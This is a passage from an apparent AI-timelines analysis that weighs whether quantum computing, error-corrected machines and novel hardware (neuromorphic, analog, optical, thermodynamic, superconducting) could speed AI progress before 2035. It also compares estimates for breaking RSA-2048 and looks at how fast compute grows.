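Spiropulu and Neven also discuss a way to train large networks. By their count, classical training takes t × n² steps for t passes over n examples through a network with about n weights. With a QRAM, they say, certain networks would need only n + t × log(n) steps, where the first n is for loading the data once. For a trillion examples and ten passes, the total would fall from 10^25 steps to about 10^12.

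At the speeds in the first crossover calculation, though, the cluster would finish its 10^25 steps in 28 hours, while the quantum computer would need three years just to load the data at 10^4 steps per second. A faster or more parallel loading system would shorten the loading time, and developers could reuse the loaded data to train many models. But the formula omits the time needed to read out a trillion weights. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that QRAM on this scale is only an aspiration and nobody yet knows how to make it both fast and resistant to errors.

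The strongest new result avoids QRAM. In a method developed by Zhao and colleagues, who include Neven, a quantum computer reads the data one item at a time. It rotates its quantum state slightly for each item, then discards the item. After enough items, the combined rotations work like a lookup table for the whole dataset, which the computer never stores. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for sorting data into two classes and for finding the main pattern in a dataset, the quantum computer's memory needs to grow only slightly as the data become more complex, while a classical computer that reads the same number of items needs exponentially more memory. The proof does not depend on any unproven assumption about what classical computers can do.

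Using real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells, the researchers estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. Even at the top of that range, the total is fewer than 60 million numbers, which fit easily in a phone. The comparison covered only general-purpose classical methods, not ones that specialists might design for a particular dataset.

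The method saves memory rather than time. If a classical computer has room for the whole dataset, its running time grows at about the same rate as the quantum computer's, and Zhao and colleagues say it may well be faster in practice. LeCun puts the text used to train a typical language model at about 90 terabytes, which any data centre can store. Dettmers worries about a different memory problem, that of moving numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. The quantum method could be very valuable for a telescope or particle collider that produces more data than anyone can store.

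Spiropulu and Neven write that "we don't know yet" whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning will matter in practice. Neural networks succeeded through trial and error long before anyone could explain why they worked, but nobody can test quantum methods that way on realistic datasets until much larger quantum computers exist.

### Sevilla's reasons for expecting little effect

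Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, said in an online discussion some years ago that he did not expect quantum computing to be a big deal for AI. He had earlier studied how fast quantum hardware was improving. He argued that exponential speedups are very hard to achieve in practice, and that quadratic ones mostly disappear when classical computers run in parallel. He also thought that, barring a breakthrough, useful quantum computers were a couple of decades away.

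His point about quadratic speedups has held up best, because it follows from the mathematics of search and because AI developers keep adding chips. His doubt about exponential speedups now needs qualifying. The 2022 experiment and the work of Zhao and colleagues are solid examples of exponential advantages in learning, one of them on ordinary data, but neither would shorten the training of a large language model.

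His estimate of two decades is the easiest of the three to overturn, because engineers can do that by building a better machine. But Dettmers's forecast of AGI in about 2036 also requires somebody to discover a learning algorithm that makes good use of the machine, and progress in hardware gives little indication of when that might happen.

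## When large quantum computers are expected

Sevilla's estimate that useful quantum computers were a couple of decades away is in effect an estimate of how long engineers will take to make qubits reliable. Today's best machines usually make an error within a few thousand operations, but breaking a common encryption key would take hundreds of millions. Better qubits alone are unlikely to close a gap that large, so nearly every plan for a large machine relies on error correction.

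### Why errors can fall faster than the machine grows

To protect an ordinary bit, an engineer can store three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Engineers therefore spread the state of one logical qubit over several physical ones and measure only how these compare, such as whether two neighbours agree. A mismatch shows that something has changed without revealing the stored value. A decoder, which is an ordinary computer program, then works out which errors most likely caused the pattern of mismatches.

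The extra qubits and checks also introduce errors. A larger code removes more errors than it adds if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, encoding "becomes self defeating", according to the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019). *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) uses simulations to estimate a threshold between 0.5% and 1.1% per operation for the surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid.

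Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual formula for the error rate of a logical qubit, p_L:

p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value undetected. A distance-7 code can correct any three errors, so a logical error requires at least four. Each time d rises by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of p_th / p, which is ten if the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold.

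The number of qubits grows only with the square of the distance. In the code that Lavasani and colleagues used, distances of 3, 5 and 7 take 13, 37 and 73 qubits. Cutting the error rate from one in a million operations to one in a trillion requires roughly twice the distance, and therefore about four times as many qubits.

Dettmers worried in 2020 that the overhead of error correction grows exponentially, but below the threshold it is the errors that shrink exponentially. The data available in 2020 could hardly support his pessimism, because nobody had yet built a working logical qubit. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, noted this at the time, and also wrote that the overhead grows only logarithmically with the reliability required. (By their own formula it grows with the square of the logarithm, which is still slow.)

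The formula assumes that errors are mostly independent. A disturbance that hits many qubits at once can cause more errors than a code of any practical size can correct, so it remained unclear after 2020 whether real machines would follow the formula.

### What the machines can do in 2026

Quantum error correction has worked as predicted so far, on a small scale. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's quantum laboratory reported that each step up in code distance on its Willow chip cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest version used 101 physical qubits for one logical qubit, which had a 0.143% chance of error in each round of checks. Google also tested a simpler code at much greater distances and found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. At that rate, a five-day computation would encounter about 120 bursts, so engineers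 will have to remove the cause.

| Type of qubit | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | Google's Willow, 2024 | One logical qubit from 101 physical ones, 0.143% error per cycle |
| Superconducting circuits | IBM, July 2026 | 70 logical qubits, 2,415 operations on pairs of them |
| Neutral atoms | Harvard, November 2025 | 448 atoms, errors below the threshold |
| Trapped ions | Quantinuum's Helios, October 2026 | One logical qubit from 73 physical ones, 0.0005% error per cycle |

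The Helios result comes from Lavasani and colleagues at the company Quantinuum. Each step in code distance made errors about 12 times rarer. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* compares their error rate of 0.0005% with a later Willow figure of 0.0772%. Their exact rate is uncertain because they saw only three failures in 29,000 runs of the largest code. They found no sign of errors that persist over time, but those runs total 580,000 cycles, too few to rule out bursts like Google's, which came about once in three billion cycles.

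The difference between 2.14 and 12 greatly affects how large a useful machine must be. If both trends continued, one logical qubit with an error rate of one in a trillion would take about 8,000 physical qubits of Willow's kind or about 660 of Helios's. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports a company projection of 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, a figure that seems to leave out the qubits that perform the checks.

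Storing a qubit is also much easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues tested operations on pairs of logical qubits, with about seven errors per 100,000, but all of these operations came from a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum computer also needs at least one operation outside that set. Performing it usually uses up specially prepared qubits called magic states, and the team names preparing these reliably as the next step. The team's main decoder also ran after the experiment ended, whereas a real computation would need corrections while it was running.

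Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes an experiment that combined all of these elements in one system of atoms. The experiment's lead author, Dolev Bluvstein, said that many technical challenges remained before anyone could build a machine with millions of qubits. IBM (2026) had by far the most logical qubits, and they performed 468 of the difficult operations. But its method was designed to detect errors during the computation, which is easier than correcting them. A computer that only detects errors has to start again when it finds one, so a very long computation would almost never finish.

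*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) scores machines by roughly the number of operations in the largest random computation they can complete with acceptable accuracy. Without error correction, Willow scored 216, an IBM machine scored 204 and Helios scored 1,504. (Some of the researchers work at Quantinuum, which makes Helios.) With error-corrected logical qubits, Helios scored only 40. The researchers used a simple error-correcting code rather than the best one, but Helios still performed much better on general computation without error correction.

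Helios is also slow, because it has to move its ions around. It performed about 300 operations per second on this test, whereas Willow performed 20 million.

### Roadmaps and how companies have kept to them

Quantinuum (2026) expects its first fully error-corrected machine, Apollo, to be available by 2029. IBM announced in 2025 that it would deliver Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits able to run 100 million operations. In 2021, Google set 2029 as its target for a useful error-corrected computer.

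Companies have kept their promises about the number of qubits better than their promises about what the qubits can do. IBM promised in 2020 to build a chip with 1,121 qubits by 2023, and did. It then went back to smaller chips with fewer errors, and the IBM machine that Proctor and colleagues tested has 156 qubits. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), a review, reports that the surface code was supposed to be the main feature of Bristlecone, a 72-qubit chip that Google announced in 2018. Google took another six years to show the code working below the threshold, on a different chip.

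Quantinuum is improving quickly, though its latest record partly reflects a different choice of code. Its September 2026 paper, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, reported that doubling a compact code's distance from 3 to 6 cut the error rate by a factor of about 4.5. The October result on the same machine had a tenth of the error rate, but used 37 data-carrying qubits per logical qubit instead of 10.

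Proctor and colleagues compared the roadmaps with past progress. Quantinuum's scores have doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's every 2.1 years. At those rates, the machines would solve the first useful problems between 2050 and 2070, and meeting a roadmap target in the early 2030s would require progress four times faster. That could happen, since the past trend comes from machines without error correction. Such machines will probably stall at around 10,000 operations, and error correction should allow much faster growth once it starts to improve performance. Proctor and colleagues think 20 to 30 logical qubits, built from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, would be enough to pass that mark. A good early test of the roadmaps is therefore whether someone builds such a machine by about 2029.

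### The falling price of breaking a code

The usual benchmark for a large quantum computer is RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Breaking it means finding the two prime factors of a number about 617 digits long, which Shor's algorithm could do efficiently. The estimated size of the necessary machine has fallen enormously:

| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
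| 2010 | about 1 billion | |
| 2019 | 20 million | |
| May 2025 | under 1 million | 5 days |
| February 2026 | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The figure for 2010 is from *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Craig Gidney at Google reached the 2025 estimate by improving both the algorithm and the error correction. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduced the number further with codes that store many logical qubits in one block. These codes need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a flat chip. The machine would also need 400,000 qubits, rather than 100,000, to finish in a day. A trapped-ion machine, which would have fewer errors but slower cycles, would need 2.7 million qubits to finish in a month.

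The lowest estimate, 22,593 cat qubits, comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits are superconducting qubits in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare, and the paper assumes that the other kind occurs with a probability of 0.05%. Nobody has built thousands of cat qubits that perform this well, so the estimate is a target for engineers.

These reductions make Sevilla and Riedel's forecast look too late. They extrapolated the number and quality of superconducting qubits and estimated, with 90% confidence, that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would arrive between 2039 and 2058, with a median of 2050. They assumed it would need about 4,100 logical qubits with an error rate of 10^-18. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives 3,969 physical qubits for each logical one, or 16 million in total. Gidney's version needs about 1,400 logical qubits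 and far fewer physical ones. Sevilla and Riedel were deliberately optimistic about hardware but did not account for better algorithms and error-correcting codes, which produced most of the reduction.

Their other forecast is harder to score. They gave less than a 5% chance of proof-of-concept error correction before 2026, and Google's Willow chip seems to have achieved this in 2024. But they defined the milestone as having enough good qubits for one logical qubit with an error rate of 10^-18, which takes roughly 4,000 qubits, and Willow has only 105.

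Some of the earliest predicted dates also look too optimistic. In a survey that Sevilla and Riedel cite, 22.7% of experts thought it likely or very likely that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 by 2030. Proctor and colleagues estimate that today's machines are about five orders of magnitude short of the number of operations needed, and IBM's Starling would be too small even if it arrived on time in 2029.

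The latest expert survey is Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Its 26 respondents gave an average chance of 28% to 49% that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in a day would exist within ten years, or by about 2035, and 51% to 70% that one would exist within 15 years. Respondents chose from broad bands of probability, and the low and high figures come from reading each band pessimistically or optimistically. The optimistic ten-year figure was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, and 34% in the institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*.

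The security consultant Marin Ivezic warns against reading too much into the jump to 49%. In *Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (Ivezic, 2026), he points out that the middle band runs from 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their answers could move the average noticeably. None of the respondents were based in China. However, they answered before *The Pinnacle Architecture* and several similar results came out, and might give higher figures now. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, still treats 2035 as an optimistic date. In *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, Shaw argues that elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much internet traffic, will become vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048.

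### Why a code-breaking machine would not be a training machine

A code-breaking computer by 2035 is therefore a serious possibility, but it would do little to support Dettmers's forecast of AGI in about 2036. Factoring suits a quantum computer unusually well because the input is tiny. An RSA-2048 key takes up 256 bytes, while LeCun estimates that a typical language model is trained on 90 terabytes of text, or 350 billion times as much. Proctor and colleagues calculate that a machine would need about 5,700 operations per second to break RSA-2048 in five days. At one byte per operation, that machine would take 500 years to read the training text once. The output of factoring is also small, just two numbers that anyone can check by multiplying them, whereas the machine would have to read out billions of weights for a trained network.

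The two tasks also need very different numbers of operations. Breaking RSA-2048 takes about 250 million on the scale that Proctor and colleagues use, while training Grok 4 took about 3 × 10^26. Even under the generous assumption of a quadratic speedup for the whole of training, 1.7 × 10^13 operations would remain, which would take the code-breaking machine 96 years.

On a faster machine, Willow, the same number of steps would take ten days without error correction. But error correction made Helios about 60 times slower in the benchmark, and a similar slowdown on Willow would extend the ten days to about 20 months. Willow would then be a very expensive way to match what ordinary chips already do, and those chips would have improved in the meantime.

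The most important difference between factoring large numbers and training a large neural network is the size of the quantum speedup. Shor's algorithm factors numbers exponentially faster than any known classical method, so even a slow quantum computer would be far faster than a classical one. No known quantum algorithm has a comparable advantage in training a large neural network. In August 2025, Acampora and colleagues, who are broadly hopeful about quantum AI, listed fully quantum AI models among their goals for more than ten years ahead, which means after mid-2035.

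Other uses of quantum computers in AI could come earlier. The memory-saving method of Zhao and colleagues needs fewer than 60 logical qubits, far fewer than code-breaking does. A machine that could break RSA-2048 would be nearly big enough to calculate the energy of FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Proctor and colleagues estimate that this calculation would take about 1,460 logical qubits and 340 million operations. Spiropulu and Neven propose training ordinary neural networks on chemistry data of this kind.

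## Neuromorphic, analog, optical and other new hardware

Quantum computers are the best-known candidate to replace today's AI chips, but engineers are also working on chips that imitate nerve cells, calculate with analog currents or light, or use random thermal noise. Most of these designs address the problem behind Dettmers's argument, that fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it.

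The problem is worst when a language model writes for one user, because it typically uses each weight it fetches only once per token. When a chip serves many users at once, it can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that each conversation also needs a record of its earlier tokens, which users cannot share. For a model like GPT-3, the record of a 128,000-token conversation would take up 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 for the weights. Training wastes less energy on fetching because the chip handles many tokens together. But reinforcement learning requires a model to write out huge numbers of attempts, so hardware that used less energy to generate text would also save energy in that part of training.

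### How far ordinary chips are from the physical limit

Landauer's limit, the least heat from erasing one bit, is

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is room temperature in kelvins. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at peak speed, or 7 × 10^-13 joules for each. That is about 240 million times the cost of erasing one bit.

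Most of this gap cannot be closed. One operation takes thousands of transistor switches, and a switch that used only the minimum energy would be useless because random heat would keep flipping it. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a very efficient chip would need about 4,800 switches per operation, each using around 60 times the Landauer limit. Charging the wires between the transistors would take about four times as much energy as the switching.

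| | Joules per 16-bit operation | Multiple of one erased bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 240 million |
| Best conventional chip, central estimate | 3.4 × 10^-15 | 1.2 million |
| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that conventional chips could become about 207 times more efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of five. They report that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years and last into the early 2040s, so this limit alone would not stop progress before 2035. (Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving relies on other limits.)

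The estimate applies to chips that are digital, work with electric charge, erase information as they compute, and keep memory separate from the circuits that calculate. New kinds of hardware differ in at least one of these ways, so they might go further.

### What a tenfold improvement would be worth

In a forecast, such hardware could either run existing algorithms more cheaply, which would extend scaling, or allow the use of an algorithm that is too slow to be useful on ordinary chips. Any of these devices would be a shift in hardware, but only the second role would be a paradigm shift in how machines learn.

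In the first role, new hardware would have a smaller effect than the advertised figures suggest. A chip that made computing ten times cheaper would equal about six years of price improvement at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1.5 times a year. But it would equal only one year of growth in effective compute, which also includes larger budgets and better algorithms. A gain of this size would matter more if growth from those other sources stopped.

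Saving energy also saves relatively little money. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A chip that cost the same and used no power would therefore reduce the combined cost by only 9%. Energy efficiency is worth much more where developers cannot get enough electricity, or where it also makes the chip faster.

### Analog computing in memory

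The most direct way to avoid fetching weights is to do the calculations where the weights are stored. In an analog chip, each memory cell holds a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell. The input is a voltage, and by Ohm's law the current through the cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. Currents that meet in a wire add up. If two cells have conductances of 2 and 3 and receive voltages of 4 and 1, the wire carries 8 + 3 = 11 units of current. A grid of such cells does thousands of multiplications and additions at once.

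IBM has carried out the best-known tests of analog chips. In 2023, its researchers ran a speech transcription network on five chips. The network had about 45 million weights; Llama 3 405B has about 9,000 times as many. IBM reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, which is about nine times the H100's figure but for less precise arithmetic. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) also cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a small language transformer, on analog hardware.

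Storing a large model this way now looks conceivable. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), from a project that IBM and Micron supported, describes a building block made from stacked flash memory that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, the weights of Llama 3 405B would take up about a hundred chips the size of an H100, but they would never have to move.

High precision is harder to achieve in analog memory. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes an improved memory cell made of material that can be glassy, crystalline or something in between. Its precision approached 6 bits, or 64 distinguishable levels. That may be enough to run a trained network, since developers already compress weights to 4 bits for this purpose. Training needs more precision because it often changes each weight by far less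 than one of those 64 steps. The cells' conductance also drifts over time, and converting currents back into digital numbers takes energy.

A chip from Peking University uses the drift to carry out part of a calculation that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain from scans, according to The Indian Express' *How Chinese researchers just mapped human brain 478 times faster*. The team reported that it was 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi* adds that the chip covers only 0.28 square millimetres and was about 4 to 36 times faster than specialised digital chips at the underlying calculations. The tests were different, but the smaller figures suggest that much of the advantage over the GPU came from building a chip for one task.

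The Peking chip is slight evidence that analog hardware could favour different algorithms. But for AI in general, the evidence supports the first role, mainly for running models that ordinary chips have trained. A less ambitious approach puts digital circuits beside the memory. Patel and Singh report that one such design, AttAcc, would run a model with 175 billion parameters up to 2.81 times faster than a conventional system with the same amount of memory. They consider such hardware, used alongside GPUs, the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem.

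### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips also keep memory next to computation, but they save energy mainly by staying idle most of the time. An artificial neuron on such a chip adds up incoming signals and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold, and it uses little energy when it isn't spiking. A spike also replaces a multiplication with an addition, since the receiving neuron only has to add the connection's weight.

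*Bridging Quantized Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) gives 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the addition a spiking network performs for each spike, and 0.23 for the usual 8-bit multiplication and addition together. The saving disappears if the network needs eight or more spikes to convey one number. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) argues that even with fewer spikes, moving data often uses most of the energy, so a spiking network saves energy only if few neurons fire and the chip can skip the work for those that don't.

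The largest neuromorphic machine is Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University says has more than two billion neurons on 960 chips and typically uses 2,000 watts. A human brain has about 50 times as many neurons, or about 100 billion, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024). The gap in synapses is wider, with about 100 billion in Darwin Monkey and at least 100 trillion in the brain. A thousand of these machines would have 100 trillion synapses but use about two megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The university says that Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of the language model DeepSeek, but its announcement gives no benchmark results.

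The most informative test used far fewer neurons. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. Every weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or +1 times a common scale, so the chip needs hardly any multiplication. The Loihi figures are preliminary estimates by a team that included Intel staff, and all the results are for one user with a text of 16,000 tokens:

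| Chip | Tokens written per second | Joules per token written | Joules per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 | 0.0037 |
| H100, same model | 13.5 | 9.8 | 0.0009 |
| Nvidia Jetson, similar-sized transformer | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.0115 |

Loihi 2 generated text with a 24th of the energy the H100 used, but the H100 was serving only one user, which leaves it nearly idle. If it served 25 users at once, each at the same speed and with about the same total power, it would use slightly less energy per token than Loihi 2. The H100 already used only a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 when reading text, which it can do in parallel. Loihi 2 therefore looks more useful for a robot or a phone than for a data centre, and a fairer comparison is with the Jetson, a small computer for such devices. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites an energy advantage of up to ten times over GPUs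 of that kind.

The adapted model was also weak. Its unmodified version averaged 39.6% on language tests, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for a slightly larger commercial one.

Further gains may come from setting more of a network's signals to zero. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained a model to do this with small signals, which removed up to 76% of its multiplications with little loss of quality. A GPU gains little from scattered zeros because its circuits work in lockstep, while a neuromorphic chip can skip them. Richter and colleagues project that their model on a neuromorphic chip would reach up to 37 times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, but they calculated this from earlier measurements and did not run the new model on the chip. *Large Language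 Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) also estimates the energy of its model's spikes without using neuromorphic hardware, and cautions that this does not establish an advantage for a whole system.

Spiking networks are hard to train because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so training has no smooth slope to follow. Researchers either use an artificial slope or train an ordinary network and then convert it to a spiking one, though a converted network often needs many time steps to reproduce the original network's values. Patel and Singh say that the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the language models in everyday use.

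Genewein and colleagues suggest that spiking neurons could bring a breakthrough in data efficiency as well as energy efficiency, which would be the second role. Darwin Monkey's chips can adjust their connections while running, but the continual learning that Karpathy wants also requires a rule for changing them without erasing older knowledge, and researchers can look for that rule on GPUs. So far, the evidence for neuromorphic chips is about energy and speed.

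### Optical computing

Optical devices can also multiply numbers. In the most common design, a device splits a beam of light in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay determines how much the halves reinforce or cancel each other, and so how much light comes out of each exit. A mesh of these devices multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix as the light passes through, and beams of different colours can carry separate calculations through the same mesh.

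Patel and Singh trace optical computing from a chip that recognised spoken vowels in 2017 to chips that performed trillions of operations per second in 2021. In April 2025, the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor had run the transformer language model BERT, an image classifier and a program that plays Atari games. By the company's figures, the processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, fewer than the H100's 1.4 trillion.

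Optical multiplication uses very little energy, but converting electrical signals to light and back takes most of the system's energy and space. Noise limits precision, and the steps between multiplications are hard to do with light. No practical optical memory exists, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for weights from electronic memory, and the original bottleneck between memory and processor would remain.

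Companies in this field have mostly turned to moving data. Lightmatter had raised $850 million by October 2025, and most of its recent products use light to connect ordinary chips. Better connections could ease the communication limit on cluster size that worries Dettmers. Optical hardware therefore has a good chance of helping scaling continue, but nothing in these results suggests a new way of learning.

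### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic computing is the strongest candidate for the second role, but also one of the least developed. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) explains that digital and quantum computers spend energy overcoming thermal noise, whereas a thermodynamic computer uses the noise to compute.

Engineers build a circuit whose possible states have different energies. Random heat keeps knocking it from one state to another, and it spends more time in states with less energy. The probability of a state x is proportional to

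exp(−V(x) / kT)

where V(x) is its energy. If one state's energy is lower than another's by kT × ln 3, the circuit will be in it three times as often. By adjusting the connections between parts of the circuit, engineers choose which states are common. Reading the circuit then gives a random sample from the distribution they want.

Many AI systems need such samples. Image generators called diffusion models start from random noise and use a neural network to remove a little of it at each step. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) replaces the network with the natural movement of a physical system, whose trained connections hold the information about what an image should look like. This is a different kind of algorithm, which ordinary chips have to simulate by generating random numbers and doing arithmetic.

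The hardware is tiny. A processor from Normal Computing, which its developers described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, had eight connected cells and could draw samples and invert small matrices. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits a design from Extropic with using 10,000 times less energy than GPUs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. Extropic's own paper presents that number as a projection for devices it could build. GPUs were also not designed to generate such small images efficiently.

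Larger images are difficult because distant parts have to influence one another, while a chip most easily connects neighbouring cells. Even the general claim that thermodynamic computing saves energy is unproven. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), which has a co-author from Normal Computing, describes better efficiency as a hypothesis and says theorists have not yet worked out the minimum resources such computations need. Thermodynamic computing could change the algorithm, but no published result shows that the new algorithm would be better at anything close to general reasoning.

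### Reversible and superconducting logic

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because it gives 0 for three of its four input combinations, so a 0 doesn't reveal which inputs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible logic, combined with circuits that recover their electrical energy, as the only way around the limit.

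To recover the energy, the circuit has to move charge slowly. In the simplest case, taking twice as long halves the loss. At the prices Ho and colleagues give, halving the speed of an H100 would mean buying a second $30,000 chip to do the same work, while reducing a $3,000 electricity bill to $1,500. Reversible logic would make economic sense only if chips became much cheaper or power much scarcer.

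Ho and colleagues add that engineers would have to substantially redesign circuits so that signals arrive at the right times. The British company Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a small test chip recovered some of the energy used in its arithmetic circuits, but that is still far from running a neural network.

Superconducting logic uses materials that lose all electrical resistance when very cold, typically around 4 kelvins. Switching one of its basic elements takes roughly 2 × 10^-19 joules, thousands of times less than switching many ordinary gates. Cooling offsets much of this saving, because even a perfect refrigerator would use 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones use several hundred. With cooling, the total is about 10^-16 joules, near the lowest figure Ho and colleagues give for an ordinary gate. The greater attraction is that superconducting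 wires carry signals with almost no loss.

The main obstacles to superconducting logic are that its circuits have few switching elements and its memory takes up a lot of space. The largest published circuits have around a million switching elements, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100. The American startup Snowcap Compute said in June 2025 that its chips would do about 25 times as much work per watt as the best available ones, even counting the power used for cooling, and planned a basic first chip for the end of 2026. Both reversible and superconducting logic would run the same programs as ordinary chips, so their role would be to extend scaling.

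### Copying or growing a brain

Brain emulation would be a paradigm shift because developers would copy an existing mind's structure instead of training a network from scratch. In November 2025, the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had nearly 10 million neurons, about one ten-thousandth as many as a human brain, and 26 billion synapses. It reproduced general features of the wiring but not what any particular mouse had learned.

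Other researchers grow real neurons on electrodes. In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that a culture of about 800,000 cells had improved at a simple version of the video game *Pong*. A human brain has about 125,000 times as many neurons. These cells use very little energy and learn from few examples, but nobody knows how to organise billions of them for useful work.

### How long new hardware takes to reach mass production

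Past chip technologies took anywhere from two years to four decades to go from early work to mass production:

| Technology | Early version | Large-scale production or use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU, an AI chip | 2013, start of project | 2015 | 2 |
| Stacked flash memory | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |
| FinFET transistors | 1998 | 2011 | 13 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
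| Phase-change memory | 1970 | 2009 | 39 |

The TPU reached production quickly because it was a new design that existing factories could make. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, took longer because it needed new light sources and mirrors. The table leaves out technologies that never reached production, so it is biased towards success.

A device that works in a laboratory in 2026 would have to reach mass production within nine years to matter by the end of 2035. If it took as long as stacked flash memory did, it would arrive in 2032, and if it took as long as FinFETs did, it would arrive in 2039. Analog chips made from flash memory have a better chance than reversible or superconducting logic because manufacturers already make flash cells in enormous numbers. AI could speed up the design, but Genewein and colleagues caution that there is a limit to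 how fast manufacturing can go.

Someone who expects AGI to come from a new algorithm on such devices has less reason to wait for factories to produce the hardware. GPUs can simulate spiking neurons, analog cells and thermodynamic circuits, though inefficiently, whereas they cannot simulate a large quantum computer. If one of these approaches learned far better than today's networks, researchers should first see signs of this in small simulations. They already publish many such simulations, and almost all the advantages they report are in energy and speed.

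## Whether growth in computing power will slow around 2030

So far, developers have gained computing power because ordinary chips have improved and companies have bought many more of them each year. They have not needed new kinds of chip. If spending on chips stops growing around 2030, AGI could come much later than recent trends suggest, even if the current paradigm can reach it without a breakthrough.

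Suppose AGI arrives when developers reach a certain level of effective compute, but nobody knows what that level is. Each tenfold increase in effective compute is then another chance of reaching it. If growth is slow, increases that could have happened within a few years are spread over decades, so more of the probability of AGI falls after 2035.

### A worked example

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, combining factors of 1.5 from cheaper computing, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude instead of one.

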